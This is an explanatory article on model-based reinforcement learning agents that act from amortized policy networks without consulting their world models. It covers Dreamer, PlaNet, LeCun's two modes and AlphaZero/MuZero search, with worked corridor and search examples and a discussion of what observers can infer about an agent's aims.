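# Amortized policies in model-based agents that act without consulting the world model

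## What does it mean for an agent to have a world model and act without it?

A model-based agent has a world model, which learns to predict how the agent's surroundings will respond to its actions. The agent can use this model to simulate several possible actions, compare their predicted outcomes and take the best. Because simulation is slow, many agents instead choose actions with a policy network, which turns the current situation into an action in a single pass. Such a network is an amortized policy when it stores the results of optimization done during training. The Dreamer agents are a well-known example. They train a policy network inside their world models and then use it to act.

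This arrangement matters to researchers who try to understand agents by examining their internals. They can often turn a world model's predictions into images, and might hope to infer an agent's goals from what it expects to happen and how much reward it expects. That hope is reasonable if the agent chooses actions by comparing those predictions. But if the policy network never receives the predictions as input, researchers need to explain why the predictions should be related to the agent's choices at all.

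### The basic terms

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn from rewards how to act over many steps. At step t the agent is in a state sₜ, takes an action aₜ, receives a number rₜ as its reward, and finds itself in a new state sₜ₊₁. What it tries to maximize is the return, which Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines as a sum in which later rewards count for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

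The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that is 15 steps away is worth 0.86 now, and one 17 steps away is worth 0.84. With γ = 0, the agent maximizes only the next reward.

A policy, π(a | s), gives a probability to each action a in each state s. The value function V(s) is the return an agent can expect if it starts in s and follows its policy. Many agents learn a network for each, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates values.

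The world model, p(sₜ₊₁, rₜ | sₜ, aₜ), gives the probability of each next state and reward, given the current state and an action. Repeatedly feeding its output back in as input produces a rollout, a simulated sequence of states and actions. Most models use an encoder to compress each camera image into a short vector, the latent state, which serves as the state instead of the image itself (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, *World Models*, 2026). One influential early system compressed frames of 64 by 64 pixels into 32 numbers.

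The computer scientist Yann LeCun gave the same definition in the spring of 2026, saying that a world model predicts the next state of the world from its current state and an action you imagine taking. If you have one, "you can use that for planning" (quoted in Brown University, 2026). The definition allows an agent to plan with its world model but doesn't require it to.

### Direct and amortized optimization

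Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, drew the distinction that the word "amortized" rests on. Millidge, in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, calls it direct optimization when an agent meets a situation and computes the best response to it on the spot. Amortized optimization starts from a collection of situations and good solutions, and fits a function that maps one to the other. A new situation then costs one evaluation of the function. Write Q(s, a) for the predicted return of taking action a in state s, and f(s; φ) for a network with adjustable weights φ. Then, for actions, the contrast looks like this:

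Direct: a*(s) = the action a with the highest Q(s, a), worked out again for every s.

Training an amortized policy means choosing φ once so that f(s; φ) is as close as possible to a*(s), on average over the training situations. Afterwards, the agent acts with a = f(s; φ).

(In practice nobody hands the learner a list of correct actions a*(s). Reinforcement learning has to make do with estimates of which actions led to more reward, and this is much of what makes it hard.)

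The term "amortized" comes from probabilistic modelling, where the step that takes the most computation is inference, or working out what the evidence implies about something unseen. *Learning Stochastic Inverses* (Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman, 2013) used "amortized inference" for algorithms that do some computation in advance so that later queries run fast. *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning* (Gershman and Goodman, 2014) argued that human reasoning works in a similar way. It noted that most inference algorithms are memoryless, so answering the same question twice takes as much computation as answering two different questions. To see whether people reuse their answers, Gershman and Goodman asked 146 subjects to guess which officers in a chain of command had taken a bribe. An officer took a bribe with probability 0.7 if the superior had taken one and 0.3 if not. Half the subjects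 answered an easy question before a harder one that contained it. In that group, a person's answer to the easy question predicted their answer to the hard one (r = 0.28), but in the group with the order reversed it did not (r = −0.11). A second experiment found that people also answered the hard question faster when the easy one had come first. The correlation is weak, but a control question with no reusable part showed none. This suggests that people reused their earlier answers, including any quirks in them, instead of working everything out again.

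A policy network stores answers in this sense and also extends them to states that never came up in training. Millidge sees this as the difference between the two kinds of agent. A direct optimizer pursues reward whenever it acts, whereas an amortized agent's weights were adjusted by reward during training, and its behavior in a new state depends on how the network generalizes. He allows that a network might learn to do some planning within a single forward pass, though he thought the architectures of the time made that difficult.

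Millidge also relates the distinction between direct and amortized optimization to the older one between agents with and without a world model. In his account, agents with a world model are mostly direct optimizers, and agents without one are amortized. The Dreamer agents don't fit this pattern because they have a world model but act from an amortized policy.

### Planning while acting and planning beforehand

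Agents with a world model are best classified by when they use it. In decision-time planning, the agent simulates possible futures from its current state, scores them, takes the first action of the best one, and repeats the process at the next step. In background planning, rollouts in the model are used to train a policy, which later acts without the model. Murphy describes the second approach as a way to "amortize the planning process into a reactive policy".

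The number of paths in exhaustive planning grows exponentially with depth. With two actions and three possible next states for each, looking five steps ahead means considering 6⁵ = 7,776 paths. But unlike a policy, which is specific to the reward it was trained on, decision-time planning can serve any reward function, as Murphy notes, including one written after the model has finished learning.

Background planning goes back to Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture. In Sutton's *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* (1991), learning both updates a model of what the agent's actions do and compiles the results of planning into reactions. When the agent acts, "no planning intervenes between perception and action". A companion paper, Sutton's *Planning by Incremental Dynamic Programming* (1991), guarantees that the reactions will eventually be optimal, though this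 may take a lot of planning. When the model changes, the reactions stay the same until planning updates them. Sutton also warned that large tasks need a learned approximation instead of a table of reactions, and that the learning methods of the day were a serious limitation.

### LeCun's two modes

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022), a position paper, proposes a single agent that can act in both ways, built from cooperating modules. A perception module estimates the state of the world. An actor proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the states that would follow, and a cost module turns those states into one number, the agent's "discomfort". The actor adjusts the sequence to reduce the predicted discomfort, outputs the first action, and begins again. LeCun calls this slow procedure Mode-2.

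In Mode-1, the fast mode, perception estimates the state and a policy module A maps it directly to an action, a = A(s). According to lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024) that summarize the paper, this process uses neither the world model nor the cost. The mode names follow psychologist Daniel Kahneman's terms for quick and deliberate thinking, System 1 and System 2.

The agent uses its slow mode, Mode-2, to train its fast one. In the procedure Rose-Hulman describes, the agent first plans in Mode-2 to find an optimal action for each step, then adjusts the policy module to bring the module's output closer to those actions. After that, the module can act alone or give Mode-2 an initial plan, which speeds up planning.

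LeCun writes that the design of the hard-wired part of the cost module "determines the nature of the agent's behavior". This is true at every step in Mode-2, but only through training in Mode-1, where the policy module learned to copy plans that the cost had shaped.

### Three uses of a world model

"Consulting the world model" can mean at least three different things, and much confusion comes from running them together:

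- State estimation: working out what situation the agent is in, including what its sensors miss.
- Prediction: working out what would follow from each action it might take.
- Scoring: working out how good those consequences would be.

In LeCun's architecture, perception estimates the current state, and the world model fills in what perception does not provide. The world model also makes predictions, and the cost module scores them. In reinforcement learning, the world model often predicts reward, so it does the scoring too. Which module handles state estimation, prediction or scoring matters less than which of the three happen when the agent acts.

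Many agents use their world model only for state estimation. An agent that sees only part of its surroundings has to maintain an estimate of the whole, and a common method is to predict the next latent state and then correct the prediction using sensor data. The world model therefore runs all the time, even in an agent that never plans, but it takes as input the action the agent has already taken. This process estimates the current state and does not compare possible next actions.

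*Latent Geometry Beyond Search* (Nguyen, Xu and Huang, 2026) tests how well an agent can act when it keeps only the encoder of a small pretrained world model. The full model normally acts through a decision-time planner, which samples 300 five-step action sequences, simulates them all, and samples again around the best, for 30 rounds. Each plan therefore takes 45,000 calls to the model's predictor. The paper replaces everything after the encoder with a small network that receives the current latent state, the latent state of a goal image and the number of steps left, and outputs an action without calling the predictor. Across four simulated tasks, each tested at two sample sizes, the network matched or beat the planner in seven of eight comparisons and used 100 to 130 times less computation per decision. On a cube-manipulation task, it succeeded 98.7% of the time against the planner's 67.0%.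 It did worse only in the smaller block-pushing sample, where it succeeded 84.7% of the time against the planner's 89.3%.

This network differs from a Dreamer-style policy in two ways. It learned from actions recorded in a dataset, so the solutions it stores come from whoever produced the recordings, not from the planner. It also still takes its goal as an input, so a person can look at the goal image to see what the agent is heading for, which a policy trained on one fixed reward doesn't allow.

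Some intermediate designs learn to propose plans but still consult the world model before acting. *LeFlow* (2026) learns to propose whole trajectories and then checks them with rollouts in the world model. In *LePlanner*, Bansal, Naphade and colleagues (2026) train a network that drafts a plan, runs it through the frozen world model, and revises it three times. This method still uses prediction and scoring, but with a total of 20 predicted steps per plan, compared with 45,000 for the sampling planner.

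Bansal and colleagues also found an odd failure they call "horizon-reset procrastination". It can arise when training rewards a controller for reaching its goal at the end of the plan, but the agent carries out only the opening of each plan before making a new one. Each new plan moves the deadline back, so the agent may keep putting off its arrival even though every plan shows it arriving.

### Two exits

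A small example shows how behaviour changes when an agent stops predicting and scoring. An agent stands in the middle of a corridor. Exit A is three steps to the left and gives a reward of 4, exit B is three steps to the right and gives 2, and no other square has a reward. The discount factor γ is 0.9. The reward arrives with the third step, so the model discounts it twice. Going to A is worth 0.9² × 4 = 3.24, and going to B is worth 0.9² × 2 = 1.62.

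Two agents in this corridor have identical, accurate world models. One, a planner, simulates both routes at every step and takes the better one. The other acts from a policy trained in the model until it moves left with probability 0.97. Both walk to A, and an observer could not tell them apart.

Now an engineer changes the reward for exit A from 4 to 1 in both world models. The route to A is then worth 0.81.

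| | Route to A | Route to B | Planner goes to | Trained policy goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 3.24 | 1.62 | A | A |
| After the edit | 0.81 | 1.62 | B | A |
| After the edit and retraining | 0.81 | 1.62 | B | B |

The planner turns round at once, because the number that changed is one it uses. The policy's input is the state, and the state is the same as before. So are its weights. It goes on moving left with probability 0.97 until somebody runs new rollouts in the edited model and trains it on the results. Even that may take a while. If the policy gives the step toward B a probability of 0.03 on each of the three squares, a rollout will walk straight to B about once in 37,000 tries, and a policy can't learn much from a route it almost never takes. (Designers add randomness to training partly for this reason.)

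Responding to the edit does not make the planner the better agent. The engineer changed only the model, not the corridor, so if the real exit A still gives a reward of 4, the planner loses 2 units of reward and the policy loses nothing. Some planners will also fail to respond to the edit. A planner that simulates only two steps, and takes the value of the last square from a critic trained before the edit, will still go left, because the critic's value for the square next to A is still 4.

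### Reading aims from the model

After the edit, both world models contain the same facts about reward, which are that A gives 1 and B gives 2. The planner tries to reach B, but the other agent walks to A. A person who could read these models directly, but knew nothing of the agents' history, would naturally conclude that both agents were trying to reach B. Studying the second agent's world model further wouldn't explain why it walks to A, because that behavior comes from the weights of a different network and from a reward that the model no longer contains.

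Before the edit, the same reading would have given the right answer for both agents. For the policy, though, that answer would have depended on the assumption that the policy had trained on this reward, in this model, for long enough, and that neither had changed since. In real agents, that assumption can fail even if no engineer edits anything. The world model may keep learning after the policy has stopped, or the agent may reach states where its policy had little training.

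Zidan and colleagues list transparency as an advantage of world models because researchers can inspect the trajectories an agent imagines, and they give Dreamer as an example. Those trajectories show what the agent predicts. When a separate network chooses the actions, researchers also need evidence that its choices still follow from those predictions before they can claim to know what the agent is trying to do.

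## How does a Dreamer agent learn in imagination, and what does it use when it acts?

Dreamer is a series of agents that Danijar Hafner and co-workers have developed since 2019. Each version learns a world model from recorded experience, trains an actor and a critic on rollouts inside the model, and chooses actions with the actor alone. This is background planning, as in Sutton's Dyna, but with neural networks instead of tables. Several agents from 2026 build on the third version, DreamerV3, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*.

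### The recurrent state-space model

The first three Dreamers share one kind of world model, the recurrent state-space model (RSSM). *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) introduced it for an earlier agent, PlaNet. The RSSM's latent state sₜ has two parts. The recurrent state hₜ is a memory that the model updates at every step. The other part, zₜ, is sampled from a probability distribution and represents what the memory alone can't determine, such as what has just come into view.

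At each step t, training runs four operations:

1. The sequence model updates the memory from the previous latent state and the action the agent has just taken: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁).
2. The dynamics predictor guesses the sampled part from the memory alone: ẑₜ ~ p(ẑₜ | hₜ). This guess is the prior.
3. The encoder infers the sampled part from the memory and the new camera image xₜ: zₜ ~ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ). This is the posterior.
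4. Three more networks take hₜ and zₜ as input. The decoder reconstructs the image, the reward predictor estimates the reward rₜ, and the continuation predictor estimates cₜ, which is 1 if the episode goes on and 0 if it ends.

Suppose a robot turns into a hallway with a door that is open half the time. The memory hₜ already reflects the turn, so the prior can predict the hallway, but it gives the open door a probability of only 0.5. Once the camera image arrives, the posterior raises that to 0.99. *NashDreamer* (2026), which adapts DreamerV3 to games with hidden information, explains that the model samples from the posterior when it has real observations and from the prior when it imagines. The door is therefore open in about half of the imagined rollouts where the robot turns into the hallway.

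PlaNet's latent state has a random part and a deterministic part. With only the random part, the model has trouble retaining information over many steps. If the random part is removed instead, the model can't represent several possible futures, and a planner can easily exploit its errors. In tests on six simulated control tasks, both parts helped, and the agent did not learn at all without the random part.

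### The training objective

DreamerV3 trains the whole world model at once, on stored sequences of images, actions and rewards. For each step, it minimizes a weighted sum of three losses:

L = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 × L_rep

L_pred = −ln p(xₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(rₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(cₜ | hₜ, zₜ)

L_dyn = max(1, KL[sg(q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ)) ‖ p(zₜ | hₜ)])

L_rep = max(1, KL[q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ) ‖ sg(p(zₜ | hₜ))])

The prediction loss, L_pred, is low when the latent state contains enough information to reconstruct the image, the reward and whether the episode continues. The other two losses both use the same Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL[q ‖ p], which is zero when the posterior q and the prior p are identical and grows as they move apart. They adjust different networks because sg ("stop gradient") makes the training procedure treat what is inside it as a constant. L_dyn trains the model to predict by moving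 the prior toward the posterior. L_rep moves the posterior toward the prior, so the encoder learns to represent images in a way the model can predict.

L_rep has the smaller weight because transitions between states are hard to learn, and the encoder should not have to match a prior that is still poorly trained. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020) gave this reason in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, the DreamerV2 paper.

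In the hallway, a prior of 0.5 and a posterior of 0.99 have a divergence of 0.64 nats (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits). If the prior had given the open door a probability of only 0.1, the divergence would be 2.2 nats. The "max(1, …)" in the formulas holds both losses constant when the divergence is below 1 nat, so they don't affect training. If the door is the only thing the model can't predict, representing it adds no penalty. Without this threshold, the easiest way to make the future predictable might be to leave the door out of the latent state.

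This objective does not refer to the actor. In DreamerV2, the world model stays fixed while the actor and critic train, so their gradients do not change its representations. The actor affects the model only through the experience it collects. Most of DreamerV3's performance depends on reconstructing the input. Hafner and colleagues tested this on 14 tasks by stopping either the reconstruction loss or the reward and value losses from shaping the latent state.

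This makes the latent state fairly easy to turn back into a picture, but it does not show which parts of the picture matter to the actor. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, argues that a state can be good enough to predict future observations and still lose distinctions that affect reward or the choice of action. In a video game, a bullet may be one pixel wide, so leaving it out barely changes the reconstruction loss.

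### Training in imagination

The actor, π(aₜ | sₜ), and the critic, v(sₜ), both take the latent state as input. To train them, the agent draws stored sequences from its experience, encodes them into latent states, and runs a rollout of about 15 steps from each state. At each step, the actor samples an action, the sequence model updates the memory, the prior supplies the next z, and two predictors estimate the reward and whether the episode continues. The rollouts don't use the decoder to generate images, which lets DreamerV2 run 2,500 of them in parallel on one graphics processor.

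The actor therefore trains mostly on imagined steps. In its Minecraft experiment, DreamerV3 trains on 32 stored steps for every new step it takes in the game. If each stored step starts a 15-step rollout, the actor trains on 480 imagined steps for every real one.

Fifteen steps are too few for most tasks, so the critic estimates what would come after them. Dreamer combines the imagined rewards with the critic's estimates in a λ-return, which it computes backwards from the end of the rollout:

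Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜ[(1 − λ)v(sₜ₊₁) + λRₜ₊₁]

At the end of the rollout, the critic's value for the last state takes the place of Rₜ₊₁. The number λ, which Dreamer sets to 0.95, determines how much the return relies on the rest of the rollout as opposed to the critic's value for the next state. (This is the indexing in DreamerV2 and in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The DreamerV3 paper prints v with the index t.)

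This example returns to the corridor with two exits, with γ = 0.9. In a three-step rollout, the agent walks left from the middle to exit A, receives a reward of 4, and the episode ends. The critic, which has had little training, values the first square on the way at 1 and the second at 2.

| Step | Imagined reward | Critic's value for the next square | λ-return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | None, as the episode ends | 4 |
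| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.9 × (0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 4) = 3.51 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 × (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 3.51) = 3.05 |

The estimate is slightly below the walk's true value of 3.24 because the critic's values are too low. The estimate for the first step would be 0.9 with λ = 0, since it would depend only on the critic's value for the next square, and 3.24 with λ = 1. Training on these returns moves the critic's value for the middle of the corridor toward 3.05 and its values for the next two squares toward 3.51 and 4.

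If exit A were one step further away, the three imagined rewards would all be 0, and the whole return would come from the critic. Real tasks are closer to this case. DreamerV3 uses γ = 0.997, so in a task that gives the same reward at every step, the first 15 rewards make up only about 4% of the return. The critic supplies the rest as a single number, which doesn't show what future event it stands for. A person who watched every rollout the actor trained on would therefore see little of what it was trained to obtain.

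### Two ways to train the actor

Once the agent has the returns, it has to change the actor's weights so that high returns become more likely. The first Dreamer, which Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019) presented in *Dream to Control*, does this by differentiating through the world model. It computes each action as

a = tanh(μ(s) + σ(s)ε)

where μ and σ are outputs of the actor and ε is random noise. For a given ε, a small change in the actor's weights φ changes the action slightly. That changes the next latent state, and so the predicted rewards and values. Every link in this chain is a neural network, so the agent can calculate the effect exactly. For the first action in a rollout, leaving out its direct effects on later actions, this is

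∂R/∂φ = (∂R/∂s₂) × (∂s₂/∂a₁) × (∂a₁/∂φ)

The middle factor comes from the world model and measures how the next state would change if the action changed slightly. The actor learns from both the rollout itself and small variations on it.

DreamerV3 instead uses REINFORCE, an older method that treats the model as a black box. It minimizes

L(θ) = −Σₜ { sg[(Rₜ − v(sₜ)) / max(1, S)] × ln π(aₜ | sₜ) + ηH[π(· | sₜ)] }

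The advantage, Rₜ − v(sₜ), is the amount by which the rollout's return exceeded the critic's estimate. Training makes the sampled action more likely in that state if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Dividing by S, the spread of recent returns, lets the same settings work for tasks with large and small rewards. H is the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness, and the small weight η = 0.0003 on this term keeps the actor trying different actions.

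Suppose that in the corridor, the actor picks a direction at random in the middle and then walks straight to the exit. Going left is worth 3.24 and going right 1.62, so a well-trained critic values the middle at their average, 2.43. At the middle, a rollout to exit A has an advantage of +0.81, and a rollout to exit B has −0.81. Repeated updates make the actor go left more and more often. The actor can learn this without representing either exit or comparing the two, because the comparison takes place in the training procedure.

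DreamerV2 can train its actor with a mix of REINFORCE and differentiation through the model. REINFORCE worked substantially better on Atari games, and differentiation through the model did on continuous control. DreamerV3 uses REINFORCE for both. With either method, the actor depends on the accuracy of the model it trained in. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) notes that errors accumulate over imagined rollouts and can bias the resulting policy.

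### What runs when the agent acts

Hafner and colleagues state that DreamerV3 selects actions from the actor "without lookahead planning". When a new image arrives, the sequence model updates hₜ, the encoder infers zₜ, and the actor uses both to compute action probabilities, from which the agent samples an action. The other networks may be running for training, which continues while the agent gathers experience, but the agent does not use their outputs to choose this action.

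| Component | Needed to choose an action? | What an observer can obtain from it |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence model | Yes | The memory hₜ, including the effect of the last action |
| Encoder | Yes | The agent's estimate of its current situation |
| Actor | Yes | The probability of each action |
| Dynamics predictor (prior) | No | What the model expected before the image arrived |
| Decoder | No | A picture of the estimated situation |
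| Reward and continuation predictors | No | The predicted reward now, and whether the episode will continue |
| Critic | No | One number for the expected return |

The first three rows give an observer a record of what the agent computed. This record is hard to read directly because the actor receives what *DiffDreamer* (2026), a paper on flying small drones, calls an "implicit latent state", rather than explicit quantities such as position and speed. An observer can run the decoder to translate this state into a picture, which may show that the agent has mistaken a closed door for an open one. That would be evidence about the action, since the actor received the same latent state.

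An observer can also read the outputs of the reward predictor and critic at every step, but the actor never receives them. If the critic's value rises as the robot approaches the door, this shows that the critic predicts more reward there, but not that the robot is approaching the door because of that reward. The critic also estimates the value of a state, not of each action in that state, so working out how much better left is than right requires first predicting where each one leads.

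When a Dreamer agent acts, it doesn't predict the outcomes of its possible actions, including the one it is about to take. An observer can generate these predictions afterwards by feeding each action into the sequence model, sampling from the prior, and decoding the result. The decoded images would show what the world model predicts, but they wouldn't show how the agent chose, because it hadn't computed those predictions when it acted.

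The one part of the predictive machinery that does run is the update of hₜ, which serves only for state estimation.

### PlaNet, which searched at every step

PlaNet has the same kind of world model but no actor or critic, so it has to plan each time it acts. It uses the cross-entropy method, a search that improves a set of random guesses:

1. Start with a broad Gaussian distribution over sequences of 12 actions.
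2. Sample 1,000 sequences, run each through the world model, and add up the predicted rewards.
3. Fit a new distribution to the 100 best sequences.
4. Repeat the sampling and fitting until there have been 10 rounds, then take the mean of the distribution for the first action.

PlaNet discards its plan after each new image and makes another. Each decision takes 120,000 predicted steps (10 rounds of fitting × 1,000 action sequences × 12 steps), while Dreamer's takes none. The repeated fitting is worth the extra computation, since PlaNet did better with it on all six tasks than when it took the best of 1,000 random sequences.

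PlaNet's search, like Dreamer's imagination, doesn't use the decoder. Unlike in Dreamer, though, the predicted rewards decide the action. An observer who stores the candidate sequences and their scores can see that one action was chosen because it led to a predicted reward of 9 and the next best led to 7, and can decode the winning rollout to see the expected outcome. In this respect PlaNet is like the planner in the corridor, while Dreamer is like the trained policy.

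*Dream to Control* compared Dreamer and PlaNet on 20 simulated control tasks with camera images as input, using the same world model for both. After 5 million steps, Dreamer's average score was 823 out of a possible 1,000, and PlaNet's was 332. Dreamer took about 3 hours per million steps, and PlaNet took about 11. With rollouts of 20 steps, Dreamer beat the alternatives on 16 tasks and tied on the other 4.

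Dreamer's lead over PlaNet could come from its trained policy or from its critic, since PlaNet counts only the rewards within its planning horizon. To separate the two effects, Hafner and colleagues trained an actor without a critic. Like PlaNet, this actor ignored rewards beyond its horizon, and it succeeded only on tasks that call for quick reactions, such as walking. Much of Dreamer's lead therefore seems to come from looking further ahead during training. The experiment did not include a planner that used Dreamer's critic to score the ends of its plans, which would have been a fairer comparison.

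The set-up may also have put PlaNet at a disadvantage. PlaNet's original experiments repeated each action for 2 to 8 simulator steps, depending on the task, but the comparison used 2 for every task. A 12-action plan for swinging up a pole on a cart would then cover 24 simulator steps instead of 96.

### From Atari to Minecraft

DreamerV2 replaced the Gaussian z of the earlier agents with a set of categorical variables, each with a fixed number of possible values. It was the first agent to reach human-level performance on 55 Atari games by learning entirely inside a separately trained world model.

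DreamerV3 added methods for handling rewards and losses of very different sizes, so that one set of settings could work across tasks. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports that the agent outperformed specialized methods across more than 150 tasks. The best known of these is collecting a diamond in the video game Minecraft, which requires finding or making eleven other items first. DreamerV3 was the first agent to do this without human data or a curriculum of easier tasks. Training took nine days on one graphics processor.

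In all ten training runs, the agent found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, but by the end of training the agents collected one in only 0.4% of episodes. Their average return was 9.1, with one point for each of the 12 items, while the best of the three other methods reached 7.1. A policy that acts without looking ahead can evidently carry out long sequences of subtasks, but it doesn't reliably finish them.

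Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) introduced in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, keeps imagination training but replaces the RSSM with a transformer, the kind of network behind large language models. It has 2 billion parameters and learns in three phases:

1. The world model learns to predict video from 2,541 hours of recorded human play.
2. The agent gains a policy head, which learns to copy the players' actions, and a reward head, which learns to recognize success at 20 tasks.
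3. The policy head trains on imagined rollouts to increase the predicted reward, while the transformer stays fixed.

In the third phase, the agent still computes λ-returns but uses only the sign of each advantage, so an action that did slightly better than expected counts as much as one that did far better. A penalty also keeps the policy close to a frozen copy of the policy that imitates people.

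Dreamer 4 never played the game while it was learning. In 1,000 test episodes of an hour each, it made a stone pickaxe more than 90% of the time and an iron pickaxe 29% of the time, and it found a diamond in 0.7%. An agent built on Google's vision-language model Gemma 3 and trained only to imitate the same players made the iron pickaxe 11% of the time. Imagination training also improved on Dreamer 4's own imitation policy, most of all on the hardest items. (The diamond rates of DreamerV3 and Dreamer 4 are not comparable, because DreamerV3 had half as long per episode and simpler controls for crafting and breaking blocks.)

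People can explore Dreamer 4's world model much more easily than earlier ones. Using a mouse and keyboard, they completed 14 of 16 set tasks inside it, such as building a wall or rowing a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier Minecraft model. But the memory of Dreamer 4's world model covers only 9.6 seconds, and objects in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason.

Its design also separates predictions from aims quite strictly. The policy receives the current task as an input, and during the test it gets a fixed list of tasks that lead step by step toward the diamond. The designers kept this input from reaching the part of the transformer that predicts the next frames, so the task can affect the predictions only through the policy's actions. An observer can read the assigned task from the input but not directly from the predicted frames. Because the policy began as an imitation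 of human players, some of its behavior may come from their habits rather than from the reward.

### Actors trained in imagination in 2026

In *DreamLander*, Nehma, Quinn and colleagues (2026) trained a DreamerV3 agent to land a simulated 15-tonne spacecraft on the Moon, using noisy readings of the terrain and of the craft's own motion. The craft touched down within 2 metres of the target at less than 0.3 metres per second. The actor received only latent states and produced the forces and turning moments to apply.

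Other work changes the world model but keeps the training procedure. In *Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models*, Li, Park and colleagues (2026) built a model with an invertible encoder, so every latent state corresponds to exactly one image. They trained actors inside it to play Atari Boxing against an opponent that often moved at random. The actors first learned to imitate recorded play, then improved in all three training runs, reaching an average return of 77.4. A DreamerV3 agent scored 64.5, but they limited its memory to three frames, which removes much of the benefit of a recurrent state.

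Li and colleagues also used models of this type for decision-time planning. On a task of pushing a block to a target position, each decision took about 10 seconds on a single graphics processor. Because the encoder is invertible, the latent state keeps every detail of the image, which gives an observer an unusually complete view of that state. In Boxing, though, the actor chose each punch without a rollout.

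## How much do AlphaZero and MuZero gain from search over their policy network alone?

AlphaZero and MuZero are game-playing agents from DeepMind. Like Dreamer, each has a policy network that can choose an action in one pass, but unlike Dreamer, they use it to guide a search before every move. Researchers can therefore measure what decision-time planning contributes by switching off the search in a trained agent and letting the network choose alone. In Go, this makes the agent far weaker. Across a wider set of tasks, mostly video games and simulated control, the network alone keeps about nine-tenths of the full agent's score.

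The method comes from AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go without records of human games. According to DeepMind (2017), the program started with a network that knew nothing about Go and combined it with a search to play against itself. Training then updated the network to predict the moves and the eventual winner, and the search used the improved network in later games. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), DeepMind extended the method to chess and shogi with a more general program, AlphaZero.

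### Monte Carlo tree search

The search builds a tree of possible futures in which each node is a state and each branch is an action. For every branch it stores the policy prior P(s, a), which is the probability the network gives the action, along with the number of visits N(s, a) and the average value Q(s, a) of the futures explored through it. One simulation adds one node to the tree, in four steps:

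1. Selection: starting from the current state, follow the highest-scoring action at each node until reaching one that the search has not tried.
2. Expansion: work out which state that action leads to, and add it to the tree.
3. Evaluation: run the network on the new state to get a prior for each of its actions and an estimate of its value.
4. Backup: go back along the path, adding 1 to each visit count and including the new value in each average.

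The score in the first step comes from a formula called pUCT. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, the paper that introduced MuZero, use this version:

score(s, a) = Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

c = 1.25 + ln[(N(s) + 19,653) / 19,652]

Here N(s) is the total number of visits to all actions in state s. The factor c rises only from 1.25 to about 1.29 over the 800 simulations that both agents run for each move in board games.

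The first term of the score favors actions that have led to good results. The second favors actions to which the network assigns high probability, and it shrinks each time the search tries the action. The search therefore starts with the actions the network rates most probable and shifts toward those with the highest values, as *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) notes in describing an AlphaZero-style search for chess. After the simulations, the agent plays the most visited action or samples one according to the visit counts. It can reuse the part of the tree below that action when it searches for the next move.

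### Training the network on visit counts

The visit counts also serve as the training target for the policy network. The search turns them into probabilities:

π(a) = N(a)^(1/T) / Σ_b N(b)^(1/T)

With the temperature T at 1, the search probabilities π(a) are each action's share of the visits. A lower temperature gives more probability to the most visited action. Training adjusts the network's probabilities p(a) to minimize the cross-entropy, −Σ π(a) ln p(a), which is lowest when p equals π.

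The network learns to produce in one pass the action probabilities that search reaches after hundreds of simulations, much as LeCun's policy module learns to copy plans made in Mode-2. The next search starts from this better prior and can improve on it again. Dreamer's actor gets less information from each imagined step, which shows only whether the one sampled action did better than expected, while a search compares many actions in the same state and gives the network a target for all of them.

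### When the prior decides the move

Search doesn't guarantee that the agent will play the highest-value move. Suppose a position offers two moves, A and B, and the network gives A a probability of 0.95 and B a probability of 0.05. Every simulation through A returns 0.5 and every simulation through B returns 0.6, so B is better. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the search starts with both values and c stays fixed at 1.25.

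After 50 simulations, A has 45 visits and B has 5. Their scores are then almost equal:

A: 0.5 + 1.25 × 0.95 × √50 / 46 = 0.68

B: 0.6 + 1.25 × 0.05 × √50 / 6 = 0.67

| Simulations | Visits to A | Visits to B | Most visited move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 5 | A |
| 200 | 144 | 56 | A |
| 400 | 221 | 179 | A |
| 800 | 323 | 477 | B |

B overtakes A in visits after about 500 simulations. With the exact formula for c, A has 333 visits and B has 467 after 800 simulations. In a shorter search, the agent plays A even though B has a higher value in its tree, because it chooses by visit count, and the visits still reflect the prior. A person who read only the values in the tree would therefore predict the wrong move.

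The prior has even more influence under MuZero's published rule, where an untried action starts with a value of 0. If the first simulation goes to A, the search doesn't try B until about the hundredth. A search of 50 simulations, which is what MuZero uses for Atari games, would never look at B at all. (MuZero also rescales values using the lowest and highest in the tree, a step this example leaves out.)

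Repeated training can correct a bad prior even if each search is short. In the version where both values are known, the first 50-simulation search gives B a target of 0.10, twice its prior. Suppose the network learns each target exactly before the next search. B's visits then rise from 5 to 9, 15, 22 and 29 over successive searches, so the search chooses B after four rounds of training. The network's prior for B is then 0.44. Training on the latest search would raise it to 0.58, and the network would then choose B without any search.

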